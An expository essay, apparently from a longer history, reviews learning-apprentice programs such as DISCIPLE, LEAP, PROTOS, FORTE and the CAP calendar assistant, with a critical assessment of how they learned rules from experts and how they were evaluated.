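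If she had already accepted the glue for a copper terminal on a cardboard strip, the program's lower bound would cover copper on cardboard, and it could not exclude the coil without also excluding the terminal. DISCIPLE-OPS treats a rejected case that fits the lower bound as an exception and stores it with the rule. Once it has collected a number of exceptions, it prompts the operator for new concepts or features that would account for them. In the loudspeaker example, the engineer would have to define the temperature of a joint, then enter a limit for each glue and a working temperature for each part.

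Tecuci thought people were much better at this than programs. *Cooperation in Knowledge Base Refinement* (Tecuci, 1992) presented NeoDisciple, in which program and expert worked together on problems that are inherently hard for a program alone, such as finding new terms and identifying which decision caused a bad result (assigning blame). This division of labour is sensible, but deciding which concepts a field requires and filling in their values for every object was a large part of knowledge engineers' work. Some of the knowledge acquisition bottleneck therefore returns when a reason lies outside the network.

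The exceptions at least show the engineer where work is needed and give her a concrete mistake to examine, as Davis's expert had with TEIRESIAS. It is worse when the program finds a substitute condition, because the rule then fits every case so far and nothing prompts anyone to look for a missing concept.

When CLINT's current language could not separate right cases from wrong ones, it moved to a more expressive language. That worked in the demonstration because the colours of the objects were already in its knowledge base and CLINT only had to start comparing them, but it could not have invented the concept of colour. If no condition in any of its languages separates a right example from a wrong one, CLINT keeps changing languages without success. De Raedt and Bruynooghe accepted that what CLINT learned depended heavily on what it already knew, and thought this problem was probably inherent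 in programs of this type.

They also criticized the DISCIPLE of Tecuci's thesis for its restricted version spaces, its limited explanations and its lack of any way to recover from errors. The last criticism still partly applies to DISCIPLE-OPS, whose published procedure has a step for widening the lower bound but none for narrowing it. If the operator accepts a bad proposal by mistake, the bound stays too wide. The program then treats later refusals as exceptions and may ask for a new concept to account for what was really the operator's error. CLINT withdraws a rule that gives a wrong answer and rebuilds it from the examples it still treats as correct.

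### Whose reasons does the rule contain?

Every condition in a DISCIPLE-OPS rule comes from a fact that the operator either stated or confirmed when the program proposed it. This gets closer to his reasons than a proof can. For example, ammeter1 was connected to node1, and a program that judged relevance for itself might have kept that fact, but DISCIPLE-OPS dropped it because the operator said "no".

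His "yes" is weaker evidence, because he was choosing from a list that the program had drawn up with heuristics that weren't specific to power systems. A person who sees a true and sensible statement about a repair may well agree that it is relevant, even if he hadn't thought of it. The connection to solar-array1 could be an example. The operator didn't mention the array when the program asked for his observations, and the connection entered the rule only because the program suggested it. He may have taken the connection for granted or been thinking only of the switch and the meter, and the dialogue produces the same rule in both cases.

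The rule also leaves out the reasoning that presumably connected the expert's observations. In daylight a solar array should produce current, and an open switch between the array and the ammeter keeps that current from reaching the ammeter. The rule contains the daylight, the array, the switch and the low reading, but the program has no concept of current to connect them. Tecuci and colleagues listed deeper knowledge of how the power system functions among the improvements still to make.

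This omission would matter in a case that the operator had not yet judged. The simulator could also turn a solar array away from the sun. If that happened while the array's switch was open, an operator thinking about current would expect the reading to stay low after the switch closed, and would look for a second fault. But the situation satisfies the widened lower bound, so DISCIPLE-OPS would cycle the switch as a routine repair without asking him.

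## Could experts teach DISCIPLE without a knowledge engineer?

People who knew DISCIPLE's methods well wrote the satellite dialogue as a worked example. Tecuci wanted subject-matter experts with no training in building knowledge-based systems to teach DISCIPLE themselves. In a proposal to DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, Tecuci promised software that would let teams of experts "with little or no knowledge base or computer experience" build large knowledge bases easily. Engineers would adapt the software to a field within weeks, and the experts would build the knowledge base within months.

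In one of the proposal's examples, a military expert teaches the program where to place a company's three platoons, using the same kind of dialogue as in the satellite example. Tecuci expected a few such exchanges to produce complex rules. Even in the proposal, though, the program would first load concepts from an existing library, so the experts would not start from nothing.

### Critiquing a battle plan

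Tecuci's group took part in DARPA's High Performance Knowledge Bases programme, which ran from 1997 to 1999. DARPA gave research groups a problem in a particular field, then a short time to extend their systems to new versions of it. The first problem was to plan how a military convoy could get past obstacles such as damaged bridges and minefields. Boicu, Tecuci and colleagues report in *Disciple-COA* that the group's knowledge base grew by 72 per cent in 17 days with almost no loss of performance, and that the system got the best scores. But a knowledge engineer had taught the system, using army manuals and an expert's sample solutions.

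The second problem was to critique courses of action. A course of action is an outline plan for a ground operation that shows what each unit will do and why. A commander's staff usually drafts several, and the commander chooses one. DISCIPLE-COA, the group's program for this problem, received each plan as a sketch map and a statement in restricted English. It evaluated the plan against the US Army's nine principles of war, such as surprise and security, and its five tenets of operations, such as agility and depth.

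The program worked by task reduction, which means replacing a task with simpler ones until each has an immediate answer. Tecuci, Boicu and colleagues, in *Rapid Development of a High Performance Knowledge Base*, show how an expert would assess the security of a plan called COA411:

1. The expert decides to consider how the plan deals with enemy reconnaissance.
2. Is an enemy reconnaissance unit present? Yes, a unit called RED-CSOP1 has a screening task, which is a form of reconnaissance.
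3. Does the plan destroy this unit? Yes, one of its tasks does.
4. The plan therefore has a strength in security.

In another plan, COA421, nothing destroys the unit, so the same questions lead to a weakness.

The expert typed each question and answer in English. DISCIPLE-COA could not understand the sentences, but it recognized names in them, such as RED-CSOP1. It looked these up in its ontology, the group's new name for the program's network of concepts, and proposed facts that might explain the step. Here the relevant facts were that this unit belongs to the Red side, that its task is SCREEN1, and that SCREEN1 is a kind of intelligence collection. The expert could recognize these facts without learning the names of many hundreds of objects and features.

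From the second step, DISCIPLE-COA formed a rule with a cautious and a bold condition, as earlier versions had done. The cautious condition covered only this plan, unit and task, while the bold one covered any plan, any deployable modern military unit and any intelligence-collection task. To avoid showing the expert proposals about hills or bridges, DISCIPLE-COA looked up which kinds of object could have an allegiance and a task. DISCIPLE-OPS would have replaced the unit and the task with "something". A rule could also include a condition under which it did not apply. For example, the rule that reports the weakness in COA421 does not apply if some task in the plan destroys the enemy unit.

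### A contest with three other systems

Alphatech, a company outside the competing groups, ran the main evaluation in July 1999, and a team of military experts marked the answers. The first two of its five parts used plans the groups had already seen, and the other three used new plans of increasing complexity. In each of these three, a system first answered a set of questions. The evaluators then released their model answers, and the group had limited time to repair and extend the system before it answered again.

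Correctness counted for 50 per cent of the mark, justification for 30, and clarity to a lay reader and citing sources for 10 each. Suggesting improvements to the plan could earn up to 10 more. The evaluators divided a system's total score by the number of model answers to get its recall, and by the number of answers it had given to get its precision. Two of DISCIPLE-COA's three rivals, Expect and Loom, came from the research institute ISI, and the companies Teknowledge and Cycorp built the third.

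| System | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DISCIPLE-COA | 114.69 | 81.99 |
| ISI, Loom | 70.20 | 57.48 |
| ISI, Expect | 63.71 | 76.01 |
| Teknowledge and Cycorp | 56.81 | 62.61 |

DISCIPLE-COA's recall could exceed 100 per cent because the markers gave credit for correct points missing from the model answers. Boicu and colleagues took the large number of these points as evidence that a very knowledgeable expert could teach the program much of his or her expertise. The program also had the highest precision, so it didn't win merely by giving more answers.

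Outside markers scored DISCIPLE-COA against competing systems, a stricter test than most learning apprentices faced. But each group built a critiquer for only part of the overall problem, so the four systems may not have answered the same questions. The groups also had different people, and a capable group with a good expert might have done well with another tool. DISCIPLE-COA's developers worked on it alongside experts during the evaluation, when its knowledge base grew by 46 per cent and ended with 342 rules. The scores can't show whether an expert could have taught it without the developers.

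### Four officers at Fort Leavenworth

The group tested this more directly in August 1999. Two lieutenant colonels and two majors, none with experience in knowledge engineering, spent a week with DISCIPLE-COA at the US Army's Battle Command Battle Lab in Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. They had about 16 hours of training over three days in AI and using the program. On the fourth day, each officer taught a separate copy of DISCIPLE-COA to judge plans by two principles of war, offensive in the morning and security in the afternoon.

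The officers took an average of 101 minutes to teach the principle of offensive, which produced 14 rules, and 72 minutes to teach security, which produced 12. Each officer taught 26 rules in just under three hours, or about one every seven minutes, far faster than the few a day that Quinlan expected from interviews. A knowledge engineer supervised each officer in case he got stuck, but Boicu and colleagues report that the officers needed little or no help with the teaching.

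However, the developers had done a great deal beforehand. Each copy started with the complete ontology and lacked only the tasks and rules. The officers also received worked task reductions for the three plans they would use, and discussed them with the developers. An officer teaching the program about security did not have to think of asking whether a reconnaissance unit was present, or whether the plan destroyed it. He entered the steps, helped find the facts that explained them, and corrected the program when it applied a rule wrongly. The resulting rules may reflect the developers' model of a critique as much as the officer's own judgement.

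DISCIPLE-COA correctly identified 17 strengths and weaknesses in the three plans the officers had used to teach it. This shows that the program could apply what it had been taught, but not that it could evaluate a new plan. Boicu and colleagues do not report how many findings were wrong or missed. The developers ran the experiment themselves and had no comparison group, such as engineers writing the same rules by hand or officers using a different tool.

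The officers liked the program. They answered a 46-question questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5. The overall scores were 82.39 per cent for how well the program suited their organizations, 76.32 per cent for its likely effect on their work, and 73.72 per cent for usability. With only four respondents, the decimal places mean very little. When asked whether the program was useful for acquiring knowledge, two officers gave it 5, one gave it 4, and one answered yes without a number.

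*An experiment in agent teaching by subject matter experts* (2000) calls the experiment successful. That is fair if it means that officers with two days of training could turn worked examples into general rules. Whether they could also have produced the examples is a separate question, which was tested better at the US Army War College.

### Teaching a program about centres of gravity

*Collaborative Assistant for Rapid Knowledge Formation and Reasoning* (Tecuci, 2004) described the next version, DISCIPLE-RKF (short for "rapid knowledge formation"). DARPA sponsored the project, which was meant to capture problem-solving knowledge that experts do not normally write down. The War College provided the problem of finding a force's centre of gravity, the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for the main source of its strength or resistance.

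The analyst first lists candidates, such as a strong leader, and then tests whether each has the capabilities that a centre of gravity needs. A leader, for example, must be protected, informed, influential and hard to replace, and must be able to communicate with the government, the army and the people. For each capability, the analyst works out what it depends on and whether an enemy could attack that. One rule that DISCIPLE-RKF learned identifies who protects the leader, then sets the task of testing whether that protection has a significant vulnerability.

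The War College used the program in two courses from 2001. In one, students analysed wars using a copy that contained their instructor's expertise, and this became part of the regular syllabus. In the other, students taught their own copies. The 2001 class taught theirs to identify candidates in historical cases such as Okinawa. The 2002 class also taught theirs to reject unsuitable candidates, and the 2003 class taught theirs to test candidates by their capabilities.

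Over the three years, 38 officers took the second course. At the end, Tecuci's group asked them whether a subject-matter expert could use DISCIPLE to build such a program with limited help from a knowledge engineer. Ten strongly agreed, 20 agreed, seven were neutral and one disagreed. These officers had taught the program themselves, so their opinion has some weight, but the question was about experts who still had some help from an engineer.

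### Five teams, one knowledge base

The 2003 class also took part in an experiment on combining the work of several experts. The program started with 432 concepts and features, 29 tasks and 18 rules. It could identify leaders as candidates but had no knowledge of how to test a candidate. The knowledge engineers and all the experts first worked through the case of Saddam Hussein in the Iraq war of 2003. They used this analysis to add 37 concepts and features to the ontology.

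Thirteen experts then split into five teams. Each team taught its own copy to test for one or two capabilities, using leaders from the 2003 Iraq war, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 and the War on Terror. The first team, for instance, covered staying informed and being irreplaceable, and its copy gained ten rules. On average, a team spent 5 hours and 28 minutes on teaching, including describing the scenarios and working out the reasoning, and produced 3.53 rules an hour. This rate was less than half that at Fort Leavenworth, where each officer had worked alone from ready-made reductions.

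A knowledge engineer then merged the five copies' knowledge bases, a small version of the pooling once imagined for LEAP. The combined knowledge base had 99 new rules. The engineer deleted four and refined 12, mostly because they duplicated others or were too general, and also merged two features that meant the same thing. The other 83 rules, an encouraging proportion, stayed as the experts' copies had learned them. But some experts had finished teaching without noticing that a rule was too broad, and someone with the right training had to find these rules.

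The teams then tested the combined program on a new scenario, North Korea in 2003. Each team judged every reasoning step that concerned the capabilities it had taught, and 98.15 per cent of the steps were correct. This is much better evidence than the 17 findings at Fort Leavenworth, because the program had to apply its rules to a leader who was not covered in the teaching.

The figure is still less impressive than it looks. It measures the accuracy of single steps, but a conclusion depends on a chain of them. If errors were independent, a chain of ten steps would be error-free about 83 per cent of the time. The figure also doesn't count steps the program should have taken but didn't. The engineer had corrected the rules before the test, so the figure reflects the work of both the experts and the engineer.

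Each team marked the results of its own teaching, so this was a weak test of whether the military analysis was right. But nobody was better placed to judge whether the program had reasoned as the team intended. Other officers could have tested the analysis, but they might have marked a step wrong simply because they disagreed with the team. Tecuci called the experiment the first of its kind. His group and the War College organized it themselves, and his report describes no comparison group.

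### What the engineers still had to prepare

Tecuci concluded that the knowledge engineer "still has a critical role to play". Someone had to develop a fairly complete and correct ontology before the teaching began, and to work out a general model of how experts solve the problem, in the form of task reductions. For centres of gravity, the engineers worked with a War College expert on several scenarios and wrote down his analysis step by step. From these steps they also identified some of the concepts the ontology needed.

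Both jobs affect which reasons the program can learn. An expert can build an explanation only from facts in the ontology, as with the engineer whose program had no concept of temperature. In the 2003 experiment, most of the new vocabulary came from the analysis before the teaching, and the five teams added only ten features in total. The model influences the reasoning more subtly. If officers following it must test a leader by a fixed set of capabilities, an officer who would normally begin with the enemy's war aims has to fit that judgement into the set or leave it out.

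The experts also found it hard to put their reasoning into words, even though they had the general model to guide them and could write in English. DISCIPLE-RKF had a modelling assistant that could suggest the next question or answer, but Tecuci thought experts needed much more help of this kind. Although DISCIPLE had made it much easier to turn an example into a rule, the ontology and the model still took skilled labour. The rates of rules per hour in both experiments leave that labour out, so they don't measure how much time DISCIPLE saved over building the whole knowledge base by hand.

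Teaching had also become a separate job. LEAP was supposed to learn from a designer's overrides while she worked on a circuit, but the officers teaching DISCIPLE set aside hours to explain their reasoning one small step at a time, rather like experts in an interview with a knowledge engineer. Unlike those experts, they only had to explain particular cases, because DISCIPLE produced the general rules.

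### What became of the explanations

*The Disciple–RKF Learning and Reasoning Agent* (Tecuci, Boicu and colleagues, 2005) still lists learning from explanations among DISCIPLE's methods, together with learning from examples and by analogy. By then the expert solved the more creative parts of a problem and the program solved the routine ones, with each asking for or offering help. Tecuci's group later applied the DISCIPLE approach to intelligence analysis, where analysts weigh evidence for and against competing hypotheses.

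But the explanations had less to account for than before. DISCIPLE-OPS had only an operator's action and a few observations from which to work out why he cycled a switch. In DISCIPLE-COA and DISCIPLE-RKF, the expert wrote out the line of reasoning, and the program looked for facts to justify each step. Because the steps are short and the expert has already stated the purpose of each one, the program is much less likely to settle on a valid explanation that isn't the expert's. This can still happen, because the program generalizes from the facts the expert selects and not from the meaning of the sentences. If an officer's answer contains a qualification that no fact in the ontology expresses, the program can repeat the wording in its own answers but can't apply the qualification.

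The rules also leave out why an expert took one line of reasoning when others would have worked. As future work, Tecuci proposed that DISCIPLE learn metarules for how an expert chooses among ways of performing a task. Suppose an officer tests a leader's protection before his communications because he thinks bodyguards are the most likely weak point. DISCIPLE-RKF could learn from the officer how to carry out both tests, but not why he started with the bodyguards.

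## What else could an apprentice do with an action it could not explain?

When a program can't explain an expert's action, the expert may have made a mistake, or the program's theory may lack something the expert knows. The failure alone doesn't show which. LEAP learned nothing from a circuit it could not verify, in effect treating the failure as the expert's mistake. ODYSSEUS treated such failures as gaps in its medical knowledge and tried to fill them.

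A made-up circuit shows how each policy can go wrong. An engineer designing a cell to store one bit draws a switch that passes the bit to the input of an inverter. She may have meant the bit to stay there as electric charge after the switch opens, which works if the rest of the circuit renews the charge often enough. LEAP could not verify this technique because its theory left out capacitance. But she would have produced the same drawing if she had meant to add a second inverter to hold the bit indefinitely and forgotten to draw it.

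LEAP's policy is to reject a drawing it cannot explain, which excludes a careless engineer's mistake but also a skilled engineer's technique. ODYSSEUS's policy, applied to circuits, would be to look for one fact that completes the explanation, such as that an inverter's input keeps its last value after the switch opens. A library of old circuits would probably support this fact, since many of them rely on it. The program could then explain the skilled engineer's cell, but it would also approve the careless engineer's cell, which loses its bit as the charge leaks away.

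Even a program that is right to assume a gap has to work out what is missing. According to Fawcett's *Learning from Plausible Explanations*, an example without a complete explanation usually has many partial ones. In the memory cell, the program could attribute the memory to the inverter or to the wire in front of it. Either assumption completes the proof, but the two lead to different predictions about other gates.

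### Tracing a failure to a doubtful number

One way to narrow the possibilities is to record why each rule is supposed to hold. In *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement*, Smith, Mitchell and colleagues (1985) designed a learning apprentice that stored rules with the deeper beliefs and approximations that justified them. They tried the idea on the Dipmeter Advisor, a Schlumberger program that infers underground structures from the tilt of the rock at each depth in a borehole.

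One of its rules identifies a late fault, a break that occurred after the surrounding rock had become compact and stiff. The rule requires a certain pattern of tilts, called a red pattern, to lie above the fault and to be less than 50 feet long. The 50 feet comes from two assumptions about faults on the Gulf Coast. The zone of bent rock beside a late fault is less than 13 feet thick, and its angle is less than 75 degrees. The length of borehole that passes through the zone is

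length = thickness / cos(angle),

and 13 / cos 75° is about 50.

Suppose the red pattern is 60 feet long, so the rule does not fire, but a geologist tells the program that this is a late fault. The program's Critic component starts from the condition that failed and works back through the justification, keeping only beliefs that could have caused this kind of error. For example, the rule assumes that the borehole walls have not caved in, but a cave-in would shorten the measured pattern, so it can't explain one that is too long. The Critic also rules out anything true by definition, and considers changing the geological theory only if nothing else explains the failure. The remaining candidates are the values for the zone's thickness and angle. For a 60-foot pattern, the zone would have to be about 15.5 feet thick at 75 degrees, or lie at about 77.5 degrees if it were 13 feet thick.

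The program would then look for other measurements to decide between them. If the case turned out to be a rare exception, it might be best to update only the statistics and leave the rule alone. If the assumed number was often wrong, someone could revise it. An unexplained action does not necessarily mean that the expert or the theory is wrong, because the rule may be a deliberate approximation. Smith and colleagues called such rules "convenient falsehoods". A strictly correct rule would require the angle of the fault, which geologists seldom know.

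The method assumes that the expert's correction is right. If the geologist had misread the data, the Critic would have singled out the same two numbers, and only further measurements could have shown that those numbers were not at fault. Justifying a rule also took a lot of work. The researchers assembled some 65 beliefs by hand for this one rule. At that rate, 50 rules would need more than 3,000 beliefs, unless they shared many of them. Smith and colleagues had a prototype that would avoid some of this work by generating rules and their justifications together from an approximate theory. They showed that such a system was feasible but reported no trial on a set of cases. If the theory itself was wrong, they could only discuss it with the specialist.

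### Learning only the part that makes no sense

LEAP treated a design as a whole, so one unfamiliar part could prevent it from learning anything. Hall (1988), in *Learning by Failing to Explain*, gives the example of an adder that differs from a known design only in its exclusive-or gate, whose output is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program that can explain the rest of the adder should be able to infer that the unfamiliar part is a new way to build that gate.

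Hall's program, PA, received two diagrams of the same device, one a high-level description and the other a finished design. In one example, slightly simplified here, the description takes the exclusive-or of two signals and delays the result by one clock tick. A selector then outputs either the delayed result or zero, depending on a control signal. The design instead delays each signal separately, takes their exclusive-or, and feeds the result and the control signal into an AND gate.

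1. **Match the edges.** PA pairs up parts of the two diagrams that clearly correspond, working inwards from the inputs and outputs.
2. **Apply known rules.** It rewrites the description using the rules it has, looking for more matches. Four of these rules show that a selector with zero on one input does the same job as an AND gate.
3. **Keep the remainder.** The only unmatched parts are "delay the exclusive-or" in the description and "take the exclusive-or of the delayed signals" in the design. PA conjectures that these do the same job. It invents a name for the job and records both ways of doing it.

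The conjecture may hold only in some settings. For instance, shifting a binary number one place to the left multiplies it by two, so a shift can replace a multiplier only when one of the multiplier's inputs is two. Hall let PA learn such rules but relied on a person to check that each use kept the circuit correct.

He ran about 20 tests of PA, none with real designs from human experts. In one, when PA could search only two rule applications ahead, it learned as a new rule that a NOR gate followed by an inverter is an OR gate, although this already followed from its existing rules. When it could search three ahead, it explained the whole design and had nothing to learn. A program can therefore fail to explain an action because it stopped searching too soon, but longer searches soon become impractical. Explaining a circuit that adds one to a two-bit number would have required PA to examine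 more than 10,000 possibilities, which would have taken over 12 hours. After it had explained four simpler circuits and kept the results as rules, it needed to examine only 19.

The outcome also depends on where the unfamiliar parts are. If they are next to the inputs and outputs, PA can't get past them and stores almost the entire design as one rule. An extended version of PA re-examined such rules whenever it learned a new one. In a worked example with three designs that contained four unknown rules, PA alone isolated one of the rules and the extended version isolated two.

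Hall assumed that the teacher presented only correct designs. If the memory cell were part of a larger circuit, PA might explain everything around it and isolate the switch and the inverter, which would show a person exactly where to look. But without a person checking, PA would learn the same rule from the careless engineer as from the skilled one.

### Asking the teacher and keeping the case

In a field such as medicine, a program may be unable to explain most of what an expert does. In *Concept Learning and Heuristic Classification in Weak-Theory Domains*, Porter, Bareiss and Holte (1990) argued that programs relying on abstract general rules are largely ineffective in such fields, and that it is better to keep actual cases, or exemplars. Their program, PROTOS, diagnosed hearing disorders by comparing each new patient with stored cases, and it asked the teacher about anything it could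 not account for.

*Supporting Start-to-Finish Development of Knowledge Bases* (Bareiss, Porter and Murray, 1989) describes an exchange from early in PROTOS's training. The patient has mild hearing loss, a dip in hearing at one frequency and a history of exposure to noise. PROTOS suggests a normal ear, because everything recorded about a stored patient with normal hearing also holds for this one. The teacher rejects the diagnosis and says the three extra findings are incompatible with it. PROTOS can't confirm any other diagnosis, so it asks the teacher for the right one, noise damage to the inner ear.

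PROTOS then asks how each finding relates to that diagnosis. The teacher answers in his own medical terms, joined by a fixed set of relations. For example, the dip "is usually caused by" noise damage, and a history of noise "is required by" it. PROTOS stores the patient as its first exemplar of the disorder, with a note of what distinguishes him from the normal case. After 175 cases, a separate copy of the program that had not been given this patient's case diagnosed him correctly. The teacher only had to explain a few differences from the stored case, including that "notch_at_4k" and "notch_4k" were two names for the same finding.

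The main test used 200 training cases from a large clinic, roughly the number that an audiologist sees in graduate school. PROTOS got 82 per cent right while it was learning, not counting the 24 that introduced a new diagnosis. It then diagnosed all 26 test cases correctly, which is impressive, but a program with a true accuracy of 89 per cent would do the same about one time in twenty. The test cases also covered only six of the 24 diagnoses. In *Book Review*, which assesses Bareiss's book on PROTOS, Reich (1991) asked why the test had left out the most common diagnosis, and what use there was in diagnoses with a single stored case that nobody could test.

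PROTOS accepted the teacher's diagnoses without checking them. It would have stored a misdiagnosed patient like any other and might later have matched new patients to him. Bareiss and colleagues acknowledged that the program did not work out what new information implied for the rest of its knowledge. They were building another program, KI, to do this for a large knowledge base about plants.

In one example, an engineer tells KI that some seeds have no endosperm, the tissue that feeds the embryo. KI infers that the embryo will starve. The engineer replies that it survives, so KI rechecks its reasoning and withdraws the weakest step, the assumption that its knowledge base listed every food source. It then asks whether the embryo gets its nutrients from photosynthesis, and the engineer confirms that some do. An exchange like this could expose a mistake on either side, because the engineer sees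 what his statement implies before the program accepts it. But KI was an early prototype, and it could make such predictions only because the knowledge base already contained a lot of botany.

### Revising the theory against many cases

One odd action may be a slip, but a theory that fails on dozens of similar cases is probably wrong. Mooney's *Automated Knowledge-Base Refinement* describes five programs from his group at the University of Texas. Each started with a flawed theory and a batch of cases with their correct answers, and changed the theory as little as possible to fit the cases.

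*Induction Over the Unexplained* (Mooney, 1993) describes the simplest of the five, a program called IOU. IOU might be given a theory of drinking vessels and have to learn what a cup is from five examples: two cups, a shot glass, a mug and a can. The theory excludes the can, which would be too hot to hold because it has no handle and no insulation. IOU then ignores every feature the theory uses, which leaves only colour, volume and shape. Both cups have a small volume, while the shot glass is tiny and the mug is large, so IOU defines a cup as a drinking vessel with a small volume. When Mooney gave ID3 the same examples without the theory, its definition of a cup was anything red, or anything white with a handle.

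IOU could only add conditions to a theory that was too broad. FORTE, a later program, could also correct a theory that was too narrow. If the theory fails to prove something true, some rule must be too narrow, and if it proves something false, some rule must be too broad. FORTE finds the rules involved, tries out changes to them, keeps the change that gets the most cases right, and repeats. Mooney's group tested it on 23 faulty programs that students had written for three exercises in Prolog, a language in which a program is a set of rules. The students had checked their work on paper but had not run it. FORTE corrected all 23 programs. It used between 35 and 121 examples for each exercise and took no more than a few minutes on average.

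Another of the programs, EITHER, worked on experts' theories. One theory had 11 rules for recognizing promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to copy a gene. The rules were so strict that they rejected all 106 cases in the collection, half of which were promoters. Using 100 training cases, EITHER raised the accuracy of this theory and another about soybean diseases by 30 percentage points each. That left very few cases from the promoter collection for testing in each run, although Mooney averaged the promoter results over 25 runs.

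Programs that could count conditions did even better on promoters, which work when enough chemical bonds form, regardless of which ones. Ordinary rules can express this only by listing the combinations, so "any three of these five" takes ten rules.

Many cases alone do not protect a theory from an expert's mistakes. FORTE kept revising its theory until it fitted every case or no change helped, so it could distort a good rule to fit one wrong answer. IOU had some protection because it used the majority label when cases looked identical but had different labels. This would not have corrected a mistake in an unusual case, which had no identical cases to outvote it.

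FORTE's work on the Space Shuttle shows the original ambiguity clearly. Mooney's group gave it a correct model of part of the shuttle's thruster system, along with simulated behaviour from a system with a leak. FORTE deleted the condition that all the fuel leaving the tank must arrive in the pipes beyond it. This deletion correctly pointed to the leak, but it would have been wrong as a correction to the model of a healthy shuttle. FORTE used the same procedure to repair a bad theory and to describe a faulty machine, so a person had to know which it had done.

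### When the program has no word for the reason

The four approaches required different kinds of work from people, some of it long before the program could learn anything.

| Approach | Needed beforehand | Needed from the expert for each case |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues' justifications | A theory of the field and the beliefs behind each rule | A correction, and help in checking the suspect beliefs |
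| Hall's PA | Some design rules | A correct design with its description, and checks on how PA used its rules |
| PROTOS | No knowledge of the field | The diagnosis, and an explanation of any finding the program could not connect to it |
| Mooney's programs | Usually a rough theory | The correct answer |

These differences matter most when the expert's reason involves a concept that the program doesn't have. Suppose an engineer rejects the cheapest suitable magnet for a loudspeaker because its supplier often delivers late. The program describes magnets only by strength, size and price, so under its theory the cheapest one is the best choice.

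The Critic would search the beliefs behind that recommendation and might fault the cheap magnet's estimated strength, even though the estimate was correct. PA would isolate the magnet as the unexplained part of the design and learn that the more expensive magnet can sometimes do this job, which is true but doesn't show when to choose it. A refinement program would look through many such choices for a recorded feature that separated the chosen magnets from the rejected ones. If the supplier with late deliveries happened to make only small magnets, the program could learn to avoid small magnets, just as DISCIPLE could rule out copper when the real problem was heat.

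Asking works better here, because PROTOS let the teacher introduce new terms. The engineer could enter the supplier's reliability and connect it to her choice, much as an expert could define a new concept for DISCIPLE. But PROTOS would have only a label for it. Reich pointed out that the original program treated hearing loss above 2 kilohertz and above 3 kilohertz as two unrelated properties. Likewise, it would treat "two weeks late" and "three weeks late" as unrelated until the engineer explained the connection.

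A patient's fear of a procedure is harder for the program to take into account than a supplier's unreliability. Once someone has entered that a supplier is unreliable, the program can use that fact in every later choice. Fear has to be entered for each patient, and the doctor may have noticed it only in the patient's manner. If the doctor chooses a gentler test because a patient is afraid but doesn't record the reason, the program may recommend that test to the next patient with the same symptoms, even if that patient isn't afraid.

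## What could an apprentice learn about a user's habits without a theory?

A program can't explain a choice that depends on something nobody recorded, but it may be able to predict the choice if the same person makes similar ones often enough. Tom Mitchell, one of LEAP's designers, tried this with CAP (Calendar Apprentice), a meeting-scheduling program he and his colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1990s. CAP induced its rules from past meetings, without a theory of why a meeting should be in one room rather than another.

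Much of what a secretary knows about one professor's calendar is useful only for that professor, whereas a theory of circuits is useful to every circuit designer. In *Personal learning apprentices*, Mitchell (1991) argued that the cost of building and maintaining a knowledge base for each user made personal software assistants impractical, and that learning apprentices might make them practical. By then, one secretary was using CAP routinely. For the two features of a meeting that he had tested, the rules CAP learned performed about as well as handwritten rules.

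### Two years of meetings

When the user entered a new meeting, CAP suggested a default duration, location, day of the week and start time. The user could keep or replace each default, and CAP used the final choices as training data, without any explanation from the user.

CAP described each meeting by a list of features. One record from Mitchell's calendar describes a meeting with a single visitor, a computer science faculty member from outside his group. The meeting was in room dh4301c and not at lunchtime. The record doesn't include the meeting's purpose or why it was in that room.

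Every night, CAP used Quinlan's ID3 method to build a decision tree from the latest 180 meetings. It turned the tree into rules, merged them with its existing rules, and ranked them all by how well each had predicted so far, so a rule that began to fail would drop below better ones. The designers chose 180 meetings by experiment, because older meetings reflected habits that had since changed. They also tried a neural network and other kinds of decision tree, but these did no better.

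*Empirical Support for Winnow and Weighted-Majority Algorithms* (Blum, 1997) compares CAP with simpler methods on the same data, using the CAP results reported in *Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994). The data covered 1,685 meetings from two years of Mitchell's calendar and 554 meetings of a second user.

Blum's best method was a version of Winnow, an algorithm that combines many simple predictors by a weighted vote. Each predictor applies to one pair of facts, such as "this is a meeting" and "the visitor is a graduate student". When both are true, it votes for whatever happened most often in the last five such cases. The algorithm halves a predictor's weight when it is wrong, and raises the weight by half when it is right but the overall vote is wrong.

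Three of the rules with the most weight for the length of Mitchell's meetings were:

- If the only visitor is from the ECE department, 30 minutes.
- If there are several visitors and they are research programmers, 60 minutes.
- If the visitors are faculty members from another university, 60 minutes.

Most of CAP's own rules were about as short. As a baseline, Blum also ran the vote with equal weights. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

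| User and feature | CAP | Equal votes, updated nightly | Winnow, updated nightly | Winnow, updated after each meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell: location | 64 | 59 | 70 | 75 |
| Mitchell: duration | 63 | 56 | 68 | 71 |
| Mitchell: start time | 34 | 22 | 45 | 51 |
| Mitchell: day | 50 | 37 | 53 | 57 |
| Second user: location | 33 | 29 | 62 | 71 |
| Second user: duration | 69 | 44 | 70 | 73 |
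| Second user: start time | 32 | 18 | 49 | 58 |
| Second user: day | 37 | 37 | 42 | 47 |

CAP beat the baseline by an average of 9 percentage points for Mitchell and 11 for the second user, so it had learned something about both users' habits. But Winnow did better on every feature, even when Blum let it update only overnight, as CAP did. The second user's locations were clearly much more regular than CAP's 33 per cent accuracy suggests.

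CAP predicted the start time correctly for only 34 per cent of Mitchell's meetings, so it can't have got all four values right more often than that. He or his secretary would have had to change something in at least 66 per cent of them. This is tolerable for defaults, since correct ones save some typing and the user would have had to enter the other values anyway, but it would be unacceptable in a program that booked meetings by itself.

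### When the term changed

At a university, many habits last one term. A seminar moves to another day, or a professor starts teaching a large class and has to see students at other times. Winnow's accuracy in predicting Mitchell's locations dipped several times over the two years, and Blum found that the larger dips fell roughly at semester boundaries.

CAP learned from only the latest 180 meetings, so old habits dropped out of its data, but slowly. Mitchell's calendar had about 16 meetings a week, so 180 of them covered about 11 weeks. Suppose a weekly seminar moves from Monday to Friday. If CAP simply went by the majority of recent cases, Friday would not outnumber Monday until the sixth week. In Blum's version of Winnow, the predictor for that seminar stores only the last five sessions, so it changes its vote after three mistakes. This version also keeps rare events for longer. An annual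 meeting soon drops out of the latest 180, but a predictor that applies only to that meeting still has the last one on record.

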